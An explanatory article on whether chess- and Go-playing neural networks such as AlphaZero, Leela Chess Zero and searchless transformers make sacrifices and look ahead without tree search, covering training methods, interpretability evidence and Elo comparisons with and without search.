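# Whether game-playing networks sacrifice and plan ahead without search

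## Policy networks, tree search and what counts as a sacrifice

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of it, are chess programs that combine a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns, in a single pass, guesses at the best move and the result of the game. The search plays out possible continuations and calls the network again on the positions it reaches. The programs play far above human level and make sacrifices, which are moves that give up a piece for a later gain.

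When the search is running, a sacrifice is easy to explain, because the program has often already reached the position where the sacrifice pays off. Researchers can also switch the search off and have the network choose a move in a single pass. The questions are then whether it still sacrifices and, if it does, whether anything computed in that pass takes later moves into account.

### What the network returns and what the search adds

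The network's two outputs come from two small "heads" on top of a shared body. The policy head gives a probability to every legal move, and a network used only for this output is called a policy network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes how one Leela network computes these probabilities. The network scores every pair of start and destination squares, removes the pairs that are not legal moves, and rescales the remaining scores into probabilities that sum to one.

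The value head predicts the result. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, AlphaZero's value head outputs one number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), with 0 for a draw, while Leela's outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) combines those three into a single score by adding half the probability of a draw to the probability of a win, so a position with a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing scores 0.65.

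Neither output is a count of pieces. A position with a missing rook can have a value close to a certain win if similar positions tend to end in wins. The network "gives something up" only by the standards of a person who counts pieces, which matters for any discussion of patience in these networks.

AlphaZero and Leela use a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each round follows moves down the tree to a position that has not yet been evaluated, uses the network to estimate that position's value, and updates the estimate for every move along the path. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain that moves with a higher policy probability or a better predicted outcome receive more visits, and that the engine plays the move with the most visits. The policy head is trained to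 match those visit counts. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) allowed AlphaZero and Leela 400 rounds per move when they compared engines in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

So the search can correct the network. If the network rates a move as poor but rates the position three moves later as excellent, enough visits will bring the later evaluation back to the root, and the program will change its choice.

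### Three ways of choosing a move

Full search is the most computationally demanding way to use the network. One-ply value lookup (a ply is one move by one side) needs less computation and uses only the value head. The program makes each legal move in turn on an internal board, evaluates the resulting position with the value head, and plays the move whose position is worst for the opponent, whose turn it now is. In the notation of Ruoss and colleagues, where V is the value and s′ is the position after move a, the program plays the a that minimizes V(s′). This requires one evaluation per legal move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, assume 20 legal moves in an average position and call that conservative; Ruoss and colleagues estimate roughly 30.

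The least compute-intensive way to choose a move is to run the network once and play the policy head's top move. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a Leela engine does the same thing when its search is limited to a single position.

The literature often calls both of the methods that need less computation "searchless". Monroe and colleagues do so, and Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes tests of the value network as evaluation without search. The term is slightly too strong for the value lookup, because a program outside the network first applies the rules of chess to move the position one ply forward. Before the network evaluates anything, a captured piece has been removed and a checkmate in one is already on the board. The program then compares all the alternatives and takes the best, as a tree search limited to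 depth one would. Miłosz and colleagues more accurately describe this line of work as "almost eliminating" search at test time.

The main models of Ruoss and colleagues are an in-between case. They receive the current position and the name of a move, and predict how good that move is. No outside program produces the next position, so the network itself has to account for what the move does to the board. An outside program still compares the predictions for all legal moves.

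Only the policy head's top move comes from a single pass on one position, without trying any moves first. Here, "searchless play" means playing that move. It is the weaker of the two low-compute methods, as Jenner and colleagues note, but it is the stricter test because any lookahead has to happen inside the network.

### Plies, puzzles and ratings

Chess players count a move by White and the reply by Black as one move. Researchers who study the insides of chess networks mostly use "move" for a ply, which is one player's turn, so the "3rd move" in Jenner and colleagues is the player's own second move. The principal variation is the line of best play for both sides from a given position. A mate in N is a position in which the player to move can force checkmate with N moves of their own, however the opponent replies. If the opponent holds out as long as possible, the mate takes 2N − 1 plies,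 so a mate in two takes three.

Most tests of tactical skill use puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website that extracts them from human games. Each puzzle has one winning line. Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles that a player solves. Solving a puzzle takes more than a correct first move, but researchers differ on what else they require. Ruoss and colleagues require every move to match the solution, whereas Sandmann and colleagues also accept a different sequence if it ends in checkmate. In their tests on forced mates, Miłosz and colleagues accept any move that keeps the mate available.

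Solving a puzzle does not, however, show that a network planned the whole sequence in advance. After each reply by the opponent, the network receives the new position as a fresh input. It carries over no plan from its previous move and doesn't need one. Solving a three-ply puzzle takes two separate choices, and the first is usually harder, because by the second the sacrifice has already happened and mate is one ply away.

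Strength over whole games has its own measure, the Elo rating. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. A player rated D points below the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. With D = 100 this gives 0.36, with D = 200 it gives 0.24, and with D = 400 about 0.09. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, according to Monroe and colleagues, who add that the exact numbers depend on the population of players.

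A network's rating can depend heavily on its pool of opponents. Miłosz and colleagues point to one network, from Ruoss and colleagues, that was rated 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament among engines. Ratings from different pools do not belong on one scale. If these two did, the formula would predict that the network scores about 3% against itself. A phrase such as "grandmaster level" therefore means little unless the reader knows the pool.

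### A knight on g6

Jenner and colleagues use one puzzle as their running example. White is to move and has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6. The black king is in the corner on h8 with a pawn in front of it on h7, and White's queen covers g8, the king's way out.

White moves the knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn, which was all that shielded the king along the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

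Now take a player who counts only material, with the customary values: pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9.

| Ply | Move | White's material, compared with the start | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knight to g6, check | 0 | The knight stands where a pawn can take it |
| 2 | Pawn takes knight | −3 | The h-file is open |
| 3 | Rook from d4 to h4 | −3 | Checkmate |

If we count only material, the knight move gains White nothing at one ply and looks like a blunder at two, when White has lost the knight for nothing. White never wins the knight back, so the count is still −3 at three plies, and the move is good only because it leads to checkmate.

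The three ways of choosing a move rely on the network to different degrees here. A tree search that follows this line reaches a finished game at the third ply, where the rules determine the result and the network's estimate isn't needed. One-ply value lookup gives the network the position after the knight moves to g6, with Black to move. The value head has to rate that position as lost for Black, although two plies remain and Black is about to win a knight. The policy network receives only the starting position. To rank the knight move first, its output must reflect all three plies, or at least features of the starting position that correlate with them.

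### Sacrifices that force a result and sacrifices that do not

Sandmann and colleagues give a definition that a computer can apply to thousands of puzzles. A puzzle counts as a sacrifice if the player's material balance is lower at any ply of the principal variation than at the start. The knight move meets this definition at the second ply.

The definition differs somewhat from what a chess player would call a sacrifice. It excludes offers that the opponent does best to decline, because the material balance never drops. Read literally, it also includes ordinary exchanges in which the opponent captures first and the player recaptures, because the balance drops for one ply in between. These differences probably have little effect on counts across a large set of puzzles.

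The larger limitation is that the principal variation is short. Jenner and colleagues note that in their puzzles it typically contains two moves by the player, sometimes three and rarely more. The sacrifices in such data are therefore forcing. Within a few moves they lead to checkmate or win more material than the player gave up, and anyone can check them by going through the replies.

Chess players also speak of positional sacrifices, in which a player gives up a pawn, or a rook for a bishop, and gets a lasting non-material advantage, such as an exposed enemy king or a piece the opponent cannot drive from its square. The material may come back thirty moves later or never, so no short line proves such a move right. The best evidence is the judgement of a much stronger engine or the results of many games from the position. Collections of puzzles with a single winning line contain hardly any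 positional sacrifices.

For a neural network, a positional sacrifice may well be an easier test of foresight than a tactical one like g6, even though its payoff lies further off. The g6 sacrifice is right only if every ply of the line works, and one extra black piece that can block the h-file turns it into a blunder. A positional sacrifice can be right on general grounds. If a network has learned from millions of games that shutting in the enemy king is worth more than a pawn, it can give up the pawn without representing any particular later move, because the sacrifice doesn't lower its estimate of the expected result.

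### Behaviour, mechanism and range

Whether networks sacrifice and plan ahead without search involves three questions. The behavioural question is whether the policy network, on its own, plays moves whose gain comes later. The mechanistic question is whether, when it plays such a move, it represents the later moves of the line and its choice depends on them. Look-ahead here means that both are true. The question of range is over how many plies the behaviour or the mechanism holds.

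Finding the right move in the g6 puzzle doesn't show that a network looked ahead. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, an online discussion of the puzzle, one commenter explains how a network could find the knight move without look-ahead. It would learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. At first it would play the move too often. Over time it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. With enough exceptions, the pattern would give the right answer nearly every time. People use such patterns too, and the commenter would play the knight move instantly in a fast game, after a glance at the conditions and without calculating.

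Behaviour on familiar puzzles cannot distinguish a network that matches patterns from one that plays the line through. The commenter doubts that experiments inside the network can either. Suppose a researcher erases the network's information about the square h4, and the network stops choosing the knight move. A network that looks ahead would have lost track of the mating square, but a pattern matcher needs h4 too, because one of its conditions is that the rook can land there safely. In the commenter's view, the difference shows only in unfamiliar cases. If no training game had a bishop dropping back to block this mate, the pattern matcher would play the knight move anyway, whereas a network that plays the line through would find the block.

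Erik Jenner replies that the two accounts are ends of a spectrum. A network might have learned the pattern for exactly these squares. It might also have learned the mirror image on the other side of the board, or the more general fact that the h-pawn cannot really protect g6 because it cannot leave the file. Each step covers more unseen positions, and eventually the pattern becomes hard to distinguish from an algorithm. He places Leela in the middle because some of its internal parts appear to handle future moves across a broad range of positions.

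The commenter proposed a thought experiment to distinguish networks that look ahead from those that don't. A network learns to predict both the best move and whether a forced mate exists, but one mating pattern is missing from the mate examples only. If the network looks ahead, it could still recognise the mate by following its own moves to the end. The commenter expected the network to fail almost always. Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing pattern was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one.

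Jenner seems right that there is no sharp boundary, and the commenter is right that a correct answer, even one that depends on the right square, is weak evidence on its own. Evidence that the same internal machinery serves many unrelated patterns would count for more. Even that would not show search in the full sense, which compares several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues say they tested for look-ahead along a single line, not for such a comparison.

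A network's planning range can mean how far away the payoff of its chosen move is, or how far ahead it holds information about future positions. A network that finds the first move of a mate in four has chosen a move whose payoff can be seven plies away, but it may have found the move by using a pattern that covers fewer plies. Evidence from inside the network measures the second kind of range. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports a range of up to seven moves for Leela's policy network, where "moves" means plies, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. In a positional sacrifice, the payoff can be sixty plies away even if the network represents no future positions.

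## How training moves the results of search into a network's weights

A policy network learns from visit counts that a search produced. If searches find a sacrifice often enough during training, the network can learn to favor it even when playing without search. How much the network retains from search depends on the training method. The two main methods are AlphaZero's loop, in which the network and the search improve each other, and supervised training on the evaluations of a finished engine.

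### The AlphaZero training loop

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a procedure that starts from random weights, uses no human games, and repeats four steps.

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 800 simulations, guided by the current network.
2. It records π, the share of visits that each move received, and picks its move at random in proportion to those shares.
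3. When the game ends, it labels every position in the game with the result z, on the value head's scale from −1 to 1.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities p come closer to π and its predicted result v comes closer to z. The updated network guides the next searches.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is the loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

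The first term trains the value head and is zero when the prediction equals the result. The second trains the policy head. It sums over all moves a and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. In chess, the program played 44 million games against itself and trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. Monroe and colleagues train their Leela networks on the same two targets.

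The result z is the same whether the win comes after 20 plies or 120, so the value head can learn from a payoff at any distance, including one beyond the reach of every search during the game. This learning is slow because each game supplies only one result, and later mistakes can make that result misleading about earlier positions. The policy target is much more informative about a single position, but it reflects only what the search reached and the value head's existing estimates of the positions where the search stopped.

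### How the search divides its visits

Silver and colleagues describe only in words how a simulation picks its way down the tree. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) writes out the rule, called PUCT, as AlphaZero's successor MuZero uses it. At each position the simulation follows the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions earlier simulations reached through move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy head assigned to it. N(a) counts the visits to the move, N counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c sets the balance between the two parts. A move with a low probability starts with a low score. As the search visits other moves, √N grows and raises that move's score until the search visits it too.

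The factor c also grows with the number of visits, but hardly at all in a search of this size. In the formula given in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), c starts at 2.5 and rises by only 0.04 over 800 visits.

According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), this kind of search converges on the position's value under best play by both sides if it runs unlimited simulations. A search of 800 simulations is not guaranteed to find that value, and a search this short can miss a sacrifice.

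### A sacrifice passes from the search to the network

This example uses the knight move to g6 from the earlier puzzle, with invented numbers. The network gives a quiet move a probability of 80% and the knight move 5%. It values the position after the quiet move at 0.10. It has not yet learned that the positions in which White has offered or lost the knight are winning, so it values them at −0.30. The example sets c to 2.5, starts unvisited moves at a value of 0, and leaves out all other moves.

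| Simulations so far | Visits to the quiet move | Visits to the knight move | Average value of the knight move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 0 | none yet |
| 95 | 94 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 176 | 174 | 2 | −0.30 |
| 177 | 174 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 174 | 626 | 0.996 |

The search first visits the knight move at simulation 20, and the network rates the resulting position poorly. The second visit comes only at simulation 96 and goes one ply deeper, to the position after the pawn has taken the knight, which the network also rates poorly. At simulation 177 the search goes another ply deeper, plays the rook to h4 and reaches checkmate, which the rules score as 1. This raises the knight move's average value above the quiet move's, and if every later visit also ends in mate, the knight move gets all the remaining simulations.

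The policy target is now 78% for the knight move and 22% for the quiet one. The network's old probabilities give a policy loss of 2.39 (with natural logarithms), and the lowest possible loss is 0.52. Training therefore raises the probability of the knight move. If White goes on to win, training also moves the value head's estimate for the position after the sacrifice from −0.30 towards a target of 1.

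Training on one position changes the weights only slightly. Suppose that after training on many similar positions, a later network gives the knight move a probability of 60% before any search. Its search no longer needs 177 simulations to find the mate. The larger gain is in searches that start two plies earlier, which now need only to reach the sacrifice because the value head rates that position as winning. The next network can then learn to play towards the sacrifice, so repeated short searches can teach a plan longer than any one of them.

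The same example also shows how the loop can train the network in the wrong direction. If the search had stopped at 100 simulations, the knight move would have had two visits and a target of 2%, so training would have pushed its probability below the initial 5%. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains that visit shares approximate the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's original probabilities. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) repeats the earlier paper's argument that computing this policy exactly gives a better target when simulations are few. The exact policy wouldn't have helped the knight move, whose average value after 100 simulations was still −0.30.

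AlphaZero has some protection against this because it adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of each search. An unpopular move therefore sometimes starts with a much higher probability and is explored early. Even so, the network can learn a sacrifice from the search only if the search goes deep enough to find that it works.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the same loop, which it calls expert iteration. It was developed independently of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. A fast "apprentice" network learns to imitate a slow "expert", a tree search, and the expert then uses the improved apprentice to search better. The paper compares the apprentice to human intuition and the expert to deliberate reasoning.

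Anthony and colleagues ran their experiments on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells and try to connect their own two sides. The first expert had no neural network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each one with random moves. The researchers trained one network to predict the move this expert chose and another to predict its visit shares, the share of simulations that went to each move. Both networks missed the expert's choice about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Training on visit shares penalises a network very little for confusing two nearly equal moves, so the network can be more accurate in positions where the choice matters.

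With more data, that network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. That is too close to half to call the network stronger, but a single pass through it now played about as well as a search with 10,000 simulations. That search was weak, though. When Anthony and colleagues put the network inside it, the new search won 97% of its games against the old one.

Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training. A network without search can thus be stronger than the searches it was trained on and still lose to the search it now guides. When an AlphaZero-style network plays worse without its search, it is being compared with the best search available to it, and a small gap could mean that search has little left to add.

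### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues used supervised learning. Their teacher was Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine with a very strong search, and it stayed the same throughout. To build their dataset, ChessBench, they extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion action values, or estimates of how good a move is in a given position. The labelling would have taken 8,864 days on a single machine.

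Each action value is a winning percentage. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and Ruoss and colleagues convert the score x with a standard formula:

100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·x))

A player who is behind by three pawns, or roughly a knight, gets a win probability of about 25%. Any forced mate counts as 100%. For the knight move to g6, Stockfish would easily find the mate within its time limit, so the label would be 100% even though White ends the line a knight down. The network is trained only on that number, without the moves that lead to the mate.

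For sacrifices, this method has one clear advantage over AlphaZero's loop. Stockfish spends 50 milliseconds on every legal move, so a sacrifice that looks bad gets as much search time as a move that looks good. The drawback is that Stockfish doesn't improve as the network does, and Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network trained in this way would significantly outperform the engine that labelled its data.

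Because every mate counts as 100%, the network doesn't score a quick mate higher than a slow one. With equal scores and no record of its earlier moves, it can switch between winning plans without completing any. In one game it passed over a mate in three for a mate in five, and some games it was winning ended in draws or losses. To deal with this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish take over when all of the network's top five moves scored above 99%, so their program did use search in overwhelmingly won positions.

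Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version only on Stockfish's best move in each position. This version, which chooses a move in a single pass, did worst. When all versions learned from the same 1 million games, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version trained on action values. Some of that difference came from the amount of data, since each position supplies one best move but about 30 action values. With equal numbers of training examples, the best-move version was still about 250 Elo points weaker. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the information lost by recording only the best move, and they suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would close most of the gap. The Hex result with visit shares supports this explanation. But the stronger versions also compare every legal move at play time, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that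 comparison from the effect of the richer training data.

### Why memory cannot explain the result

The largest network could not have solved most of the test puzzles just by remembering positions from training. It solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles. Although the training set is very large, it contains only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions. Even if the network solved all of those puzzles from memory, it must have solved about 95% of the others without having seen their starting positions. The overlap is higher for ordinary test games, where 14.7% of positions also occur in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game.

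This argument rules out only the recall of whole positions. A network could also pass the test by recognising a familiar mating pattern among unfamiliar pieces. Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game, is a harder test for a network that relies on such patterns, at least in the opening. The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, had a rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz games and 1539 in Fischer random games against other programs. The two ratings may not be on the same scale, so the difference of 515 points is only a rough measure, but it suggests that much of what this network had learned depended on the usual arrangement of the pieces.

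The copy of Stockfish was also incomplete. In Ruoss and colleagues' engine tournament, their largest network finished about 400 Elo points below Stockfish, and they concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach. Better labels did not help a small network, whose puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3% when they raised Stockfish's time from 50 to 500 milliseconds per move. So the obstacle, at least for a network of that size, was how much it could learn from the labels. Larger networks and more data steadily improved results, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether further scaling would close the gap.

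### Exchanging training compute for search compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, always with a search of 64 nodes, meaning 64 positions in the tree. He then took models from different stages of training on the 9-by-9 board and had them play with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed at play time for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. This trade-off held down to a search of a single node, where the network plays on its own.

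At that rate, a program that gives up a 64-node search needs about 34 times as much training, provided that each node takes the same amount of computation and the rate holds over the whole range. The extra training happens only once, whereas a search uses computation on every move of every game.

Jones had expected the same improvement in play to take much less compute at play time than in training, because a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might occur. He was surprised that one kind of compute could so easily replace the other. The same reasoning suggests that training should replace search least well in rare positions with unusual tactics, which a search can work out on the spot but which training does little to prepare the network for. Many sacrifices occur in such positions, but because the positions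 are rare, an average over whole games would hardly show the weakness.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to Jones's data that accurately extrapolated how strength changes with the size of the search at play time. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero agents on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If its scaling law also applied to chess and Go, networks up to 100 times larger could have made AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero stronger for the same training compute. The paper cautions that chess and Go are much larger games and work differently, and notes that small networks have the advantage of answering faster when time is limited.

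That reason is strongest for a program that calls its network hundreds of times per move. AlphaZero's designers had to build a network fast enough to search with. Someone who wanted the best possible play from a single pass would probably build a larger and slower one. Tests that switch off AlphaZero's search are therefore better evidence of how that network plays than of how well a network could play without search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) still cites Jones's result for the exchange rate. His figure comes from a single board size in a game with very simple rules, so there is no strong reason to expect the same number in chess.

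### What complexity theory rules out

Jones also found that the compute needed for perfect play at Hex rises about sevenfold with each step in board size, or more than 100,000-fold from the 3-by-3 board to the 9-by-9. This growth raises the question of whether a single pass through the network could ever be enough.

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete. The problem is to decide whether a player can force a win from a given position. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p is some polynomial. No algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with n can solve the problem for every n, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

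One pass through a network is a polynomial-time algorithm. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the board. The work inside each layer does grow, but only polynomially. A transformer that treats every square as a separate input, as Monroe and colleagues' does, compares all n² squares of an n×n board with one another, which takes about n⁴ comparisons per layer. So no single network can evaluate every position correctly on boards of every size. The same limit applies to the policy head, because one can construct positions in which exactly one of two plans wins and finding the right one amounts to solving the hard problem.

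The theorem applies to play with a fixed search budget as well as to play without search. A budget of 800 simulations multiplies the work by a constant, so AlphaZero cannot play perfectly on every board even with its search on. Only a search whose budget grows exponentially with the board avoids the limit. The theorem also does not rule out perfect play by a separate network for each board size. Each network's weights could hold the results of an exponentially long training run, and nobody has proved that networks of polynomial size trained this way would fall short of perfect play.

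The argument does not apply to the ordinary 8-by-8 board, because complexity theory describes only how difficulty grows with board size. The number of positions on that board is finite, so a table with the best move for each would give perfect play in one lookup. Nobody can build the whole table in practice, and existing tables cover only positions with at most seven pieces. It is not known how much of the whole table a network of practical size can compress.

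Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant, which gives some evidence on whether the number of sequential steps limits networks. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If sequential steps were the main limit, 32 layers should have done better than 16. The test is imperfect because a deeper network with the same number of parameters has narrower layers, and the loss of width may have cancelled the gain from depth. The number of layers also doesn't translate into a number of plies, because a layer works on all the squares at once, and one learned pattern, such as the mate on the h-file, can cover three plies in a single step.

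## Playing strength when the search is switched off

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much AlphaZero and T82, a large Leela network, lose without search by entering three versions of each in the same tournament. One version played the policy head's top move, one used one-ply value lookup, and one ran a tree search of 400 simulations per move. The eleven players also included two versions of Stockfish and three of the transformers they had trained on Stockfish's evaluations. Every pair played 400 games from standard openings.

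### One network with and without its search

| Network | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Expected score against the same network with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy head's top move | 1777 | 1.8% |
| AlphaZero | One-ply value lookup | 1992 | 6.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | – |
| Leela (T82) | Policy head's top move | 2292 | 3.7% |
| Leela (T82) | One-ply value lookup | 2418 | 7.4% |
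| Leela (T82) | 400 simulations | 2858 | – |
| 270M transformer | Compares its predictions for all legal moves | 2299 | no version with search |

The percentages come from applying the Elo formula to the rating gaps. The ratings reflect results against all opponents, so the score in a particular pairing may differ. Leela's policy head is rated 566 points below the full program, which gives it an expected score of 3.7%, equivalent to seven or eight draws and no wins in 100 games.

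These gaps are large, but a better network can make up for much of the missing search. Leela's value lookup was rated 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, for an expected score of 43%. Leela's policy head would score about 26% against the same opponent.

One-ply value lookup was stronger than the policy head in both programs, by 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. The tournament doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking one ply ahead and how much from using a different head.

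The 270M transformer, the largest of the three, matched Leela's policy head, even though the transformer compares all legal moves. The comparison slightly favours Leela, because its network also receives the earlier positions of the game. Adding parameters alone was bringing smaller gains by this point. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised the transformers' rating by 234 points, and going from 136 million to 270 million raised it by another 40.

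The gap also depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues had the Leela versions play on Lichess, mostly against other programs, where the policy head was rated 2224 and the full search 2620. This gap of 396 points, compared with 566 in the tournament, raises the policy head's expected score against the full search from about 4% to about 9%. The tournament figure is more reliable because the two Lichess ratings are based on only 37 and 44 games.

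Ruoss and colleagues fixed the absolute level of the tournament's rating scale by setting the 270M transformer's rating to 2299, the rating it had earned against programs on Lichess. The tournament therefore does not independently confirm that the transformer plays at 2299.

### Longer searches

A search of 400 simulations is small. AlphaZero used twice as many per move in training, and tournament programs use far more. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured one network over a much wider range of search sizes. The network was AlphaZero-style, with 6.32 million parameters, and trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Braun then played it against versions of Stockfish 13 limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

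| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy head only) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Without search, the policy head was rated 1,593 Elo points below the longest search. Under the Elo formula, it would be expected to score about one point in 9,600 games, which is too extreme a prediction to check. Half of the total gain from search came from the first 100 simulations, and the last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137 Elo points.

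Braun tested every setting against two opponents, in matches of 100 games. The two rating estimates for each setting differ by 59 points for the policy head, 128 points at 100 simulations and 4 points at 100,000. The gain from the first 100 simulations is therefore uncertain by a hundred points or more, but it is still by far the largest gain. His ratings are not comparable with those of Ruoss and colleagues.

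Braun's policy head learned from searches that grew from 300 to 600 simulations per move during training. Without search, it plays about 800 points below the final network using a search of only 100 simulations. It had to imitate a search that improved as the network did, and a single pass through the network reproduced only part of the result. The Hex network, which matched the search it had learned from, was imitating an unguided one.

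More search can also make up for a smaller network. Braun trained a smaller version with about 470,000 parameters, roughly a thirteenth of the original number. With 100,000 simulations per move, it reached 2,873, close to what the full-sized network reached with 1,000 simulations.

### Stronger networks without search

Monroe and colleagues report the strongest published single-pass result in this line of work. Their Leela network has 191 million parameters, and Leela Chess Zero has released it as BT4. They played 200 games between each pair of players and again set the 270M transformer to 2299 to match the scale of Ruoss and colleagues. BT4 scored 2374 with its policy head and 2466 with one-ply value lookup. An older convolutional Leela network of similar size scored 2096 and 2168.

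A single pass through BT4 is rated 75 points above the 270M transformer, a difference about as large as the combined margins of error (±37 and ±36). BT4 uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the 270M transformer.

Monroe and colleagues did not rate BT4 with search in this tournament, so the results don't show how much search still adds to its strength. They did compare the networks with search on both sides, in 2,000-game matches at three time limits. Leela with BT4 beat Leela with the older network by 105 to 112 rating points. Without search, the difference between the two networks' policy heads was 278 points.

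One explanation is that the search corrects many of the older network's mistakes, so the quality of its first guess matters less. However, the two tests are not quite alike. The matches with search gave both versions equal time instead of equal numbers of simulations, and about half of those games were draws. Frequent draws between strong programs shrink their rating differences, even if one program evaluates positions much better.

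A network's rating without search might also be low because nobody trained it to play that way. As Miłosz and colleagues point out, Leela's training games come from a program that searches, and a policy head playing alone will reach different positions. They trained BT4 for a further 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search, rewarding only the result. The version with the highest rating gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points and scored 520 out of 1,000 against the original. They caution that this was the best of many settings, so part of the gain may be luck. If this mismatch explained much of the low rating, one might expect a larger gain, although 2,000 steps is a short run.

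*CHSM8* (Badanin, October 2026) still described programs with search as far stronger than any network without it. Badanin's own network, which learned from human games, reached a rating of 1,890 without search, measured against a version of Stockfish limited to 2,000. He notes that this figure is not a human tournament rating or a Lichess rating.

### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero made an earlier comparison of this kind in Go, rating the full program at 5,185 and its raw network, without search, at 3,055. The gap of 2,130 points is much larger than any in the chess tournaments and implies that the raw network would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program.

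That doesn't mean Go networks depend more on search than chess networks do. Under the rules DeepMind used, a game of Go almost always has a winner, so draws don't hide a stronger player's advantage. The full program also had five seconds per move on specialised hardware, which allowed considerably more search than the 400 simulations in the chess tournament.

The raw network was still a strong player. Thanks to two years of progress in training, it played almost as well in a single pass as AlphaGo Fan, which had used tree search on many machines to beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. The raw network was rated 89 Elo points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

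### The dispute over "grandmaster"

FIDE, the International Chess Federation, awards the Grandmaster title to players who reach a rating of 2500 and achieve strong results in several tournaments. The title below it, International Master, requires a rating of 2400. Players earn both titles mainly in classical games, which last for hours.

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, which Ruoss and colleagues first released in February 2024 and later retitled, based its claim of grandmaster level on an online rating. Its 270M transformer reached a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The transformer's rating was 2299 in 228 games played mostly against programs.

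They offer three possible explanations for the difference of 596 points:

- Humans tend to resign lost positions, but programs play on, and the transformer sometimes fails to finish games it is winning.
- Humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart.
- The transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than humans do.

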